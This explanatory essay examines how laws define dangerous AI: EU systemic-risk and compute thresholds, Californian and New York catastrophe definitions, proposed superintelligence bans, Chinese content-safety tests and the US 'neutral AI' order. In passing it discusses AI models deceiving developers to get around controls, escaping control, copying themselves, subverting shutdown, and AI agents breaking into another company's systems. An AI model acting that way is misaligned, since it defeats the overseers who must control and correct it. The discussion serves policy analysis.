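Rudner's argument about the consequences of mistakes applies to all four rules. Sullivan, in *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models*, argues similarly that researchers have to validate machine-learning models to a higher standard when errors would do more harm. The formula for listing a harmful chemical also applies here. Suppose "dangerous" means at least doubling a novice's chance of success, as in the invented example. If the pooled estimate roughly follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, its interval implies a probability of about 13 per cent that the models are dangerous. A regulator who minimizes expected loss would then restrict them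 if it judged missing a dangerous model to be more than about seven times as bad as restricting a harmless one, but not if it judged the two mistakes equally bad.

The finding of "no significant difference" is weaker than it sounds because few participants succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for many more people to finish, and experts and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 12 per cent without language models and 27 per cent with them. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds. A company that cited the main result as proof of safety would be relying on a test that would probably have missed such an effect. But a campaigner who cited only the 1.42 estimate would omit that the researchers chose this analysis after the trial and that its interval includes the possibility of no benefit. A rule that set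 the outcome measure and the burden of proof in advance would stop both from choosing whichever result suits them.

*CB Threat Models* reports that Anthropic considered CB-1 "likely crossed" by Claude Mythos Preview, a model from 2026, and mentions that the model saves even experts substantial time. Time saved by experts is weak evidence that a model has crossed a threshold about people with basic training, because novices may benefit less. Hong and colleagues note that experts can spot a wrong answer and ask a better question, while novices may be unable to do either. In their trial, people who used the language models more did not do better at the one task where the researchers checked this, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. However, Anthropic may have had other evidence, and its model was newer than any in the trial.

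Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. Their volunteers had four hours of training in using language models, and later models may be better at the things that went wrong, such as choosing the right materials. The results appeared in February 2026, six months after the last session, by which time the companies had released newer models. If a government had to wait for a trial like this before restricting a model, it would usually be judging one that people had stopped using. Requiring such a trial before each release would delay every new model by at least eight weeks, including those that turned out to be harmless.

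## Systemic and catastrophic risk in European and American AI law

A company can reword its capability thresholds at any time, which is one reason to define dangerous AI in law. Lawmakers usually have to identify the models that worry them before anyone has been hurt. The EU's AI Act of 2024 describes the danger in broad terms and uses the amount of computing used to train a model as a shortcut for identifying which models pose it. California and New York define the danger by the number of deaths and the dollar value of damage.

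### "Systemic risk" in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act places extra duties on developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". They must test these models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A model is in this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

Article 3 defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". A systemic risk is a risk specific to such capabilities that has a "significant impact" on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", meaning through the businesses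 that build on a model and their customers.

| Words in Article 3 | Kind of criterion | What someone still has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| "match or exceed" | Descriptive | Which tests to use for the comparison |
| "most advanced" | Mostly descriptive | Which abilities make a model advanced |
| "reach" | Descriptive | Whether to count users, businesses or countries |
| "reasonably foreseeable" | Evaluative | How much foresight to expect of a developer |
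| "significant" | Evaluative | How large an effect has to be before it matters |
| "negative effects" | Evaluative | What is bad for people or for a society |

Officials who accept the same figures for newspaper sales and chatbot use could still disagree about whether a chatbot has a negative effect on society. If millions of people ask it about local politics and local newspapers close as a result, one official may see harm, while another may think that readers are now better informed.

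The Act's evaluative words affect the developer's duties more than they affect which models the Act covers. Officials classify a model under Article 51 mainly by its capabilities, which is a fairly descriptive test. The developer then has to judge which systemic risks the model poses and how far to reduce them.

Officials need a way to tell whether a model's capabilities match those of the most advanced models, but tests of general ability are hard to design. Article 51 therefore presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication). *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), points out that passing this threshold is sufficient but not necessary. The Commission can also apply the rules to a model below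 the threshold after considering seven criteria, including the model's size, test results and number of users.

### The same model above the line and behind the frontier

Engineers estimate training compute from a model's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and its tokens (the fragments of text it learns from). Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the total is

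6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵.

The model used 3.6 times the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations, so the Act presumes that it has high-impact capabilities. Engineers would get the same answer whatever they think of AI regulation. But California's law does not cover the model, because it used only 36 per cent of the 10²⁶ operations at which that law begins to apply.

The model can also fall outside the European definition as developers release better ones. Under Article 3, a model has high-impact capabilities if it matches the most advanced models, so one that qualified at release may no longer qualify two years later. The compute presumption still applies, because the amount of compute used to train the model hasn't changed. But the Act lets a developer argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, and the developer could point out that the model has fallen far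 behind. If the Commission agreed, it would lift the extra duties even though the model's capabilities had not declined.

The growth hormone cut-off has the same property, since a man whose height stays the same can become "too short" if everyone else grows taller. This may not matter much for height. But the danger of a model that could help someone attack a power station depends on whether the station's defences have improved, and the release of a better model does not show that they have.

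A more capable model can also take less compute to train. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released earlier that year. GPT-5 was more capable in most respects. For GPT-5, OpenAI relied less on a huge initial training run and more on the later stage, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. Training each model probably took more than 10²⁵ operations, so the European presumption would still have covered both. But a threshold between the two amounts would have covered only GPT-4.5, the less capable model.

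### How rules fail through their proxies

Another LawAI paper, *The governance misspecification problem*, calls this kind of failure "misspecification", meaning that a legal rule relies on a proxy that does not serve the rule's purpose. A rule is overinclusive if it covers cases outside its purpose and underinclusive if it misses cases within it. Some mismatch is usually worth accepting. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer observed that a speed limit of 55 is easier to follow and enforce than an order to drive safely, even though some people drive safely at 60 and others dangerously at 40.

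American export controls on supercomputers are the closest precedent for a compute threshold. They were meant to keep hostile countries from using powerful machines to design missiles and nuclear weapons. In 1991 the government defined a supercomputer as one that could exceed 195 million theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers kept improving, so the government raised the figure to 1,500 million in 1994, 7,000 million in 1996, and then four more times, reaching 85,000 million in 2000. The threshold had grown about 436-fold, doubling roughly once a year. By then, buyers could get round any limit by linking many small computers, but the government kept using the measure until 2006.

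An opponent can also exploit the wording of a rule. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to place nuclear weapons "in orbit around the Earth". The Soviet Union then developed a missile that would enter an orbital path but come down before completing a circuit. Because it would not complete an orbit, the missile complied with the treaty while threatening the United States from space. In 2011 Nevada passed the first American law on driverless cars, but defined them too broadly. The definition covered vehicles that used AI to drive themselves without a person's active intervention, which technically included new cars with automatic collision avoidance. The legislature had to replace the law.

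The words "in orbit" and the supercomputer figure were both precise, and these cases required no disagreement about values. A descriptive criterion lets opponents agree on whether a rule applies, but it doesn't ensure that the rule applies to the right things.

LawAI expects a fixed threshold for training compute to cover some models it shouldn't and miss some it should. As computing gets cheaper, more developers will cross the threshold with models that are no longer remarkable. As training methods improve, models below it will become more capable. The paper reports that the cost of training a simple image-recognition program to 93 per cent accuracy fell from $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

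To limit the damage, the paper recommends using fewer proxies, reviewing rules regularly, updating them quickly and writing their purpose into the text, so that courts can interpret an ageing proxy in light of that purpose. It acknowledges that agencies often treat reviews as box-ticking and that there is little evidence on whether purpose clauses work. A purpose clause also brings back some of the judgement the proxy was meant to avoid. If a park bans "vehicles" for the safety and comfort of visitors, a judge ruling on an electric wheelchair must decide how much each aim matters.

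The account assumes that a rule has a purpose it can be measured against. The paper acknowledges that this purpose may be a weighted mixture of many goals that nobody can state in full. Legislators who voted for the same bill may have wanted different things from it, and one may have supported it because of what another calls a loophole.

### What to put in a definition of "frontier model"

Lawmakers often call the most advanced models "frontier models". LawAI's paper on that term compares five kinds of criteria for defining it. Choosing among them is largely a trade-off between how easy a criterion is to check and how closely it matches what the law is meant to regulate. Compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk.

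| Criterion | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Technical inputs, such as compute | Easy to measure, and a developer can estimate them before training | Training methods improve, so the figure loses its meaning |
| Capabilities | Closer to what the law is about, and robust when training gets more efficient | Hard to measure, and usually unknown until after training |
| Risk | Can exclude capable models that have been shown to be harmless | Even harder to measure |
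| Unfamiliarity | Covers dangers that nobody has thought of yet | Needs a proxy or an official to say what is familiar |
| Use, such as the number of users | Indicates how far some harms could spread | Says too little about a model to stand alone |

The unfamiliarity criterion has a precedent in American chemicals law. The Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of substances that companies have manufactured in the country, and any substance not on the list counts as new and faces extra control. Under a similar AI rule, a model would leave the class once regulators understood it. The AI Act's comparison with "the most advanced" models can also let old models leave when newer ones overtake them, but this is a worse reason because it applies whether or not anyone has learned what the old models can do.

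California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, shows how much a law's scope can depend on whether two criteria are joined by "or" or "and". The version the state senate passed in May covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations *or* models likely to perform as well as one trained with that many operations in 2024. After complaints that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators dropped the performance test. The final version, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, covered models trained from scratch with more than 10²⁶ operations *and* at a cost of more than $100 million.

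The May version would have covered a future model that reached the 2024 standard with a tenth of the computing, but the final version would not. The final version would also have excluded a model trained with ten times the threshold if the training cost $50 million. The change protected developers with small budgets and accepted that some of their models might be dangerous. Because both drafts consist mostly of technical conditions, a reader could easily mistake this choice between competing interests for a technical correction.

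The paper also suggests dividing the work between legislators and an agency. A statute has more democratic legitimacy, but an agency can usually change a regulation faster than Congress can change a law. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump has since revoked, combined the two approaches. It described the models in terms of "serious risk" to security, required the Commerce Department to write technical conditions, and set an interim threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

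In the United States this division has become legally riskier. Until 2024, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. In 2011, for example, a court deferred to the Energy Department's decision that a "small electric motor" could have up to 3 horsepower, although manufacturers objected that anything over 1 horsepower was too powerful to be small. The Supreme Court ended this practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, so a judge would now decide which reading was better. LawAI therefore advises Congress to state explicitly that an agency may define "frontier model" and update the definition. If Congress only lets the agency change a compute figure, the agency may be unable to switch to another measure when compute is no longer a useful one. But if the permission is very broad, unelected officials would decide which models to regulate, and a court might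 strike it down.

### Counting deaths and dollars

California's 2025 law SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish how they assess and manage "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will "materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

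New York's legislature passed its RAISE Act in 2025 with a threshold of 100 people killed or seriously injured. Amendments then replaced this with California's definition, which sets the threshold at more than 50. The change aligned the two states' laws and did not depend on any new finding about AI.

A numerical threshold settles how severe an event must be. If a model helps someone release nerve gas and 60 people die, the company cannot argue that the event fell short of a catastrophe. People who disagree about AI could still agree on the numbers. But the laws apply to risks, so developers have to judge events that have not happened. The definition gives no number for how likely an event must be and relies on the word "material" instead. Koessler and colleagues would have a regulator set both the severity and the probability, whereas these laws fix only the severity.

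The definition also leaves out many harms, some of which the European one could include.

| Event | Catastrophic in California and New York? | Systemic in the EU? |
|---|---|---|
| A model gives expert help with a nerve gas attack that kills 60 people | Yes | Probably |
| The same attack kills 40 people | No | Probably |
| A criminal supervises every step of a model's cyberattack on hospitals, and 60 patients die | Probably not, because a human was in charge | Probably |
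| A model acting alone cheats 3 million people out of $400 each, in separate frauds | Only if they count as a single incident | Possibly, as harm to society |
| Employers use a model that rejects a million applicants because of their race | No | Possibly, as harm to fundamental rights |
| A model's false stories change the result of an election | No | Possibly, as harm to society |

(For the European column, the risk also has to come from the capabilities of the most advanced models. A cheap program that discriminates just as badly would not pose a systemic risk.)

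The American definition excludes many harms that the European one includes, so it leaves less to argue about. The narrower definition is a choice about which harms deserve special attention, and a legislature can have good reasons for making it. Laws against discrimination and fraud already exist, and a developer with a short list of dangers may take each one more seriously.

The phrase "single incident" also favours the concern of the regulator who wanted to protect the town from one chlorine leak that killed many people at once. The frauds in the table would cost their victims $1.2 billion, as much as a large industrial disaster, but the law may treat them as 3 million small events. The law also counts a death and a serious injury equally. Dividing $1 billion by 50 gives $20 million per person, though legislators may have picked the two figures separately without comparing them.

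### Which incidents companies have to report

Thresholds for catastrophic risk affect what companies must plan for, but what the public learns depends partly on how the law defines an incident. The AI Act defines a "serious incident" as one that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights. Under SB 53, a "critical safety incident" includes harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, and theft or loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. It also includes cases where a model uses deception to get around its developer's controls, but only outside a test designed to provoke this and only if the deception shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. Companies normally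 have 15 days to report an incident in California and 72 hours in New York.

Under these definitions, California and the EU would treat an attack like the one by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face differently. If AI agents break into another company's computers without hurting anyone, the event does not count as a loss of control that causes injury, and the damage is probably far below $1 billion. In California, the duty to report would then depend on whether the agents had deceived their own developer in a way that showed a greater risk of catastrophe. In the EU, it might depend on whether the damage was serious or the agents exposed personal data. A company might therefore have to report only one of two attacks in which the agents did the same things, because only that one leaked a hospital's records.

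Rules that require incident reports only when harm occurs leave out near misses, which can be the most useful incidents to report. If airlines reported only crashes, investigators would not learn about two planes that passed 30 metres apart. Such rules could also mislead the public, since a year without reported incidents might mean either that AI systems were under control or that they had escaped control without injuring anyone.

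A federal proposal defines a reportable event differently, without requiring that anyone be hurt. In October 2026 President Trump set up a task force on AI. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* cites media reports that its charter proposes to examine whether AI laboratories should have to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass safeguards. Users try to bypass chatbots' safeguards every day, so a literal duty to report every attempt could overwhelm officials with trivial cases.

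Limiting reports to "unauthorized" actions would not avoid the difficulty. LawAI's paper on misspecification describes how the American law against computer hacking forbids accessing a computer "without authorization" or exceeding the access authorized. Read literally, the law made it a crime to break a website's terms of service or look at social media at work, and prosecutors charged some people on that basis before courts narrowed the law's meaning.

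### Banning a system by its outcome or by its precursors

Incident reports are filed after the event, so they cannot help if the event is human extinction. Campaigners who fear this outcome want to ban artificial general intelligence (AGI) or the "superintelligence" that might follow it, so they need to define what they would ban. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, a lawyer's post on the discussion site LessWrong, criticizes proposals to ban any AI development that could lead to human extinction. It argues that such a rule cannot apply until the damage is done, when nobody will be left to enforce it.

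She argues that most laws can tolerate vague words because society can survive the mistakes. If a court confuses manslaughter with murder, the result is a tragedy for a few people. A ban on AGI would leave little room for mistakes, and companies pay lawyers to find out how far a rule lets them go. She compares this with multinationals that avoid most of their tax without breaking the law. She expects an AI ban to resemble the AI Act's list of prohibited practices, which restricts selling and using certain systems but not building them. That list relies on fines, which a rich company can treat as a business cost.

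Her alternative is to ban measurable precursors and make companies liable whatever they intended. Nuclear agreements, she writes, use figures such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and missiles that can carry 500 kilograms over 300 kilometres. Her tentative examples for AI are a system's abilities to copy itself without help, acquire resources on a large scale, and deceive people systematically.

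Part of this argument is too strong. "Could lead to human extinction" describes a risk, and officials can apply a rule about risk before any harm occurs, as they do when they close an unsafe bridge. But they would disagree about which models meet the definition. One expert might think that almost any advanced model could lead to extinction, and another that none could. The definition therefore fails the practical test for a descriptive criterion, and a company could contest every decision.

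The nuclear comparison also supports a different conclusion from hers. Inspectors can weigh plutonium before anyone builds a bomb, which makes it more like computing power than like a talent for deception. She dismisses limits on compute as a blunt measure that policymakers would choose because it is easy. But LawAI points out that nobody can usually measure a model's capabilities until after training. A rule against developing models that can copy themselves would tell a company that it had broken the law only once the model existed. A ban on development probably needs a physical limit as well, even a crude one. (The nuclear figures are also less like bans than she implies. The plutonium and uranium quantities guide inspectors on how much missing material would matter, and the missile figures come from an arrangement for controlling exports.)

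A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced on September 23, 2026 defines artificial superintelligence both by comparison with human ability and by the capacity to cause disaster. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of the bill, describes it as a system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or could easily be modified to do so. It also covers a system with "sufficient capabilities to plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity". The bill would permanently ban developing or deploying such a system, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison for people and a "corporate death penalty" for companies.

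The wording of the ban varies between accounts. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quotes a definition that covers a system that "exceeds" human performance across "most domains". A model that equals people in a third of all domains would not meet this definition, but it might meet the summary's if a third counts as a "broad range". Neither version specifies whether the human is an average person or the best in the world at each task. If "match" and "broad range" are read generously, the ban could cover models already on sale.

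The disempowerment clause forbids the capability rather than the event, so officials would not have to wait for the outcome. But they could not test for this capability directly, any more than for the ability to build novel weapons, so they would have to rely on precursors. According to the summary, a new agency would watch for some of these, including models that subvert shutdown commands or carry out unauthorized cyberattacks.

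The bill would also pause the development of "advanced AI" until the agency has written rules. The News International's *Democrats propose AI training permits with up to 20 years in prison* reports that the head of the agency would set the criteria for "advanced" through a rolling threshold. This is close to LawAI's advice on updating, though it also lets one official decide which research has to stop.

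### "Super intelligence" in the White House accord

While Sanders and Casar want to ban superintelligence, the federal government has begun to use the term for all AI. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that an executive order of September 29, 2026 tells federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" wherever the law permits. For now, the new term keeps the old one's statutory definition, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set, and can therefore include a spam filter.

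The order reverses the usual method of a persuasive definition by keeping the description and substituting a more admiring word. The motive is public. International Business Times UK's *Trump Calls AI "A Very Bad and Inaccurate Name"* (2026) quotes the order's statement that official terminology should reflect the "limitless opportunities" that these technologies create, and Common Dreams quotes Trump as saying that the new name "sounds much better". As with "unsafe" in food law, the word alone may mislead people, in this case into thinking that the government owns machines that surpass human beings.

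The two meanings of "superintelligence" already conflict in public use. Trump told the United Nations in September that "we will only encourage superintelligence", and Casar replied as though Trump meant the technology the bill would ban. The Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) still uses the word for models that exceed human-level intelligence. If Congress passed a ban without defining the term, and a court applied the executive order's definition, the ban would cover spam filters.

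On the day of the order, Trump and leaders of six technology companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord apparently does not define its main term. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a one-page document, and neither the law firms' summaries nor the long quotations in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* include a definition. The order does not mention the accord, so the order's borrowed definition does not clearly apply to it. According to Arnold & Porter, the accord's commitments apply to "every company that is training and deploying frontier models", a phrase that LawAI considers too unclear to use in a law without a definition.

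The companies promise to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, check that the controls work, hire an outside auditor, and have a board committee oversee this work. The standard throughout is whether the controls operate "as intended". Each company decides what its controls are intended to do, so two auditors could approve two companies with very different ideas of what is safe. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord names no common auditor or single testing method, and leaves the companies to agree on standards at regular meetings.

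Vague terms do less damage in a voluntary promise than in a ban. But Arnold & Porter warns that a company that breaks its promise could face legal action for deceiving customers or investors, and that insurers and courts may come to treat the commitments as normal practice. A judge might then have to decide what a company meant when it promised to monitor "alignment", with little guidance from the text.

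The federal definition of AI may change. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until late November, to propose a statutory definition of "Super Intelligence" and to advise whether it should replace the existing one. The order does not specify whether the proposal will be public, and only Congress can adopt it. If a definition covering only very capable systems replaced the current one, every law that relies on the current definition could lose part of its scope, including laws unrelated to catastrophic risk.

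Members of Congress have meanwhile drafted other bills. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three that were under discussion in early December: the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and give the government power to block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

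The SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. This is openly a value judgement, and the bill assigns it to an official whom Congress can question. The bill would also let the government's AI testing centre require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on the inputs to developing them. An inspector could check a limit on inputs during training, but checking a limit on capabilities would need a test that both sides accepted. Most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months. A compute figure written into the bill today could be out of date before it took effect, since the supercomputer threshold rose nearly sevenfold in 2000 alone.

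## Political values in Chinese and American rules for AI output

California and New York define catastrophe by deaths and financial damage, so their definitions do not cover what a chatbot tells people about politics. China and the US federal government both have rules on that. China requires chatbots that serve its public to uphold "Core Socialist Values". The US government has decided to buy only models that are "neutral". The American rule is much narrower, because it governs what agencies buy and not what the public may use. Officials in both countries have to decide whether an answer is politically acceptable, even though "neutral" sounds like a demand for no political values.

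### China's list of 31 risks

Seven Chinese central government agencies, including the internet regulator and the police ministry, issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* in 2023. The measures apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China, but not to research or to tools that a company uses only internally. Their stated aims are to promote the "healthy development" of the technology and to protect national security, the public interest and citizens' rights.

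Article 4 requires providers to uphold the Core Socialist Values, an official slogan listing twelve values that include patriotism, harmony, democracy and freedom. A value like harmony would be hard to test for in a chatbot, but the article also lists specific content that the law already forbids, such as incitement to overturn the socialist system and material that undermines national unity or harms the nation's image. Providers must also prevent discrimination and respect copyright and privacy.

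In February 2024, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, turned these duties into a list of 31 risks under five headings in its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China kept the same risks and headings in their national standard GB/T 45654-2025, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), which took effect on November 1, 2025.

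| Heading | Number of risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Violating the "socialist core values concept" | 8 | Inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image, promoting pornography |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender or health |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing copyright, revealing trade secrets |
| Violating other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, breach of privacy |
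| Failing the needs of particular services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers in medicine or finance |

Testers with different politics could mostly agree on what is pornographic, but they would find it harder to agree on what counts as "harming the national image", because a true report of a food scandal might qualify. Only one of the eight risks under the first heading mentions falsehood. Under the standard, providers should also make answers conform to "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception", so a correct answer that most people reject could count against a chatbot. Four of the five headings end with an "other" category, so they can cover risks that are not listed.

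The Chinese word in the title, *ānquán*, means both safety and security. The drafters used "security" in their English title, while the translators at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) mostly chose "safety" because they thought the text was mainly about preventing accidents, not sabotage. The list looks stranger if the word is translated as "safety". Criticism of a political system is not a safety matter under ISO/IEC Guide 51, since it injures nobody and damages no property, but a government that regards such criticism as a threat to the state can easily call it a security matter.

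The 2024 text also included a passage telling providers to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or help someone make biological weapons. The writer Bit Wise reports in *China's GenAI Content Security Standard* that the May 2024 draft of the national standard no longer contained this passage. None of these dangers is among the 31 risks, although researchers who hold the Catastrophic Conception of AI safety would rank them first.

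### How a chatbot passes the Chinese test

Under the standard, a company may not use a source of training data if more than 5 per cent of a sample from it contains "illegal and unhealthy information". The company must then test the finished model with three banks of questions.

| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90 per cent of answers contain none of the risks |
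| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95 per cent |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | Refuses no more than 5 per cent |

The third bank has to include questions about China's political system, beliefs, history and "heroic martyrs". To pass, a general-purpose chatbot therefore has to discuss these subjects in an acceptable way rather than avoid them.

The figures are less precise than they look because a tester must first decide whether an answer contains a risk. The standard lets each company set its own rules for this decision, so two companies could mark the same answer differently. A score of 90 per cent can also hide a weakness in one area. The first question bank needs only 50 questions for each of the eight risks under "socialist core values", or 400 out of 2,000. A random sample of 1,000 would then include about 200 of them. A chatbot could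 fail half of those and still pass this test if it answered everything else acceptably, though it might fail the refusal test.

Regulators reduce this freedom in practice. According to Bit Wise's account of the 2024 draft, the standard is not legally binding and nearly all developers run the tests themselves. But the authorities also test models before the public may use them, and provincial offices often want higher scores than the standard requires. NetEase, which sells compliance services, advises developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions and to show a refusal rate of at least 97 per cent.

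Bit Wise concludes that political censorship is the "bottom line" of the standard, and notes that the keyword lists and refusal tests concentrate on the first two headings. Those headings also cover terrorism, ethnic hatred and discrimination, which many democracies restrict too, but this doesn't justify a rule against harming the national image. CSET's *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025) likewise attributes the standards to leaders' concern about content the Communist Party finds objectionable, and doubts that companies rushing to release new models will follow them closely.

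### The American order, word by word

On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), an order that tells federal agencies to buy only large language models developed under two "Unbiased AI Principles". The order cites an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's Founding Fathers because, it says, the generator was trained to put diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) before accuracy. It adds that the government should hesitate to regulate AI in the private market but, as a buyer, must not pay for models that sacrifice truth to ideology. This is a reasonable argument for a buyer to make, since a federal archive that asks for a picture of the Founding Fathers should get one that looks like them.

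The first principle, "truth-seeking", requires a model to be truthful when users ask for facts or analysis. The model must prioritize "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and acknowledge uncertainty where "reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". An agency can often check this without taking a side, for example when a model gives the wrong year for the Declaration of Independence. It is harder to agree on which information is "reliable", because an official who distrusts universities and one who distrusts industry will rely on different studies and so find the evidence contradictory on different subjects. Officials must also decide how strong the evidence has to be before a model may state something without a caveat, which, as Rudner argued, depends on how bad a mistake would be. "Objectivity" also requires a judgement about which facts to include, because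 a list of true statements can still be slanted.

The second principle, "ideological neutrality", says that models must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". "Nonpartisan" is fairly easy to apply if it means not favouring Republicans or Democrats. "Neutral" is harder, because a model can only be neutral between particular positions, and the order doesn't say which positions deserve equal treatment. A model that gave equal weight to every position would be wrong about settled facts, such as the shape of the Earth.

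Models must also not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers influence every answer when they choose the training text and the people who rate the model's replies, so there is no untouched answer of the kind "manipulate" suggests. In practice the word means changing answers for a bad reason. "Dogma" is also a judgement, since few people call their own principles dogma.

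DEI is the only dogma the order names. The order describes DEI as including both the suppression of facts about race or sex, which few people would defend, and the "incorporation of concepts" such as unconscious bias and systemic racism, which many social scientists use and others reject. Putting both under one name can make using a disputed concept seem as blameworthy as hiding facts, much as in Stevenson's persuasive definitions. Defenders can fairly reply that "such as" introduces an example, so the order also covers right-wing dogmas, but DEI is the only one a company can be certain it must avoid. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) quotes Trump as saying that Americans do not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models, which gives companies little reason to expect even-handed enforcement.

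The definition's last sentence forbids developers to "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" unless these are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user". "Intentionally" excludes a slant that a model picked up by accident from its training text. Investigators could sometimes tell from a company's records whether a slant was intentional. The exception for accessible judgements is the most descriptive part of the definition, because political opponents can use the same method to check whether a developer has published its instructions to the model. The exception also resembles Aberdein's test of openness. Read literally, it would let a company sell a model with openly progressive instructions, but the sentence before it still forbids favouring DEI, so an agency would have to decide which sentence prevails.

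### One question about mortgages

Suppose an official at a federal housing agency asks a chatbot why a bank rejects Black mortgage applicants more often than white ones. The bank rejects 20 per cent of Black applicants and 10 per cent of white applicants. Among applicants with similar incomes and credit scores, the figures are 12 and 10 per cent. Analysts dispute the second pair of figures because the bank kept poor records of applicants' savings. They also disagree about whether to adjust for credit scores at all. If past discrimination lowered some applicants' scores, the adjustment removes part of the gap the official is asking about.

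| The chatbot's answer | Likely objection |
|---|---|
| Most of the gap comes from differences in income and credit history | It treats credit scores as a fair baseline |
| The gap reflects systemic racism, which works partly through credit scores | It uses a concept that the order lists under DEI |
| It describes both explanations and the dispute between them | Some people think one explanation is a dogma, and others think it is too well established to be only one view of two |
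| It gives only the figures | It still has to choose whether to include the adjusted ones |

A model could give any of these answers without stating a false figure. "Truth-seeking" therefore rules out very little here, and an official who applies "neutrality" has to take a position on the argument about credit scores. The third answer is probably the best one for a civil servant, but that judgement is based on what helps her, not on the definition. The second answer is the easiest to fault under the order, but it might be acceptable if the civil servant had asked about systemic racism, because the user would then have prompted it.

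A Chinese chatbot could face a similar question about why people in a minority region earn less than other citizens. It couldn't safely refuse, because the bank of questions it should answer includes ethnicity. An answer that blamed state discrimination would probably fail for "undermining national unity". Two testers who privately disagreed about the government's policy could both predict this, because they know the government's position. They would be reporting an authority's judgement, as an insurance clerk does when she looks up what doctors count as treatment.

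### What a test of neutrality measures

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how agencies carry out the president's policies, had to turn the order into instructions. Its *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) repeats both principles but leaves out the words "such as DEI". Agencies must ask every seller for its acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or its data, guides for users, and a way to report answers that violate the principles. They can also ask for the developer's instructions to the model, details of changes made to comply with foreign regulations, and the results of tests for bias. OMB gives one example of such a test, "prompt pairs for politically-oriented topics".

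In a test of this kind, an evaluator might ask a model for 100 pairs of essays, such as one for and one against a higher minimum wage. If the model helps equally with both sides in 92 pairs, but refuses one side or writes a noticeably worse essay for it in the other 8, it scores 92 per cent. This score measures neutrality only if neutrality means treating two opposite requests alike and the evaluator has chosen the right opposites.

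The assumption works well enough for the minimum wage. But suppose another pair of prompts requests one essay claiming that vaccines cause autism and one denying it. A model that adds a warning only to the first essay loses points for neutrality, even though "truth-seeking" requires the warning. The evaluator can drop this pair because the evidence has settled the question, but she then has to decide which other questions are settled, and people disagree about whether those about systemic racism are.

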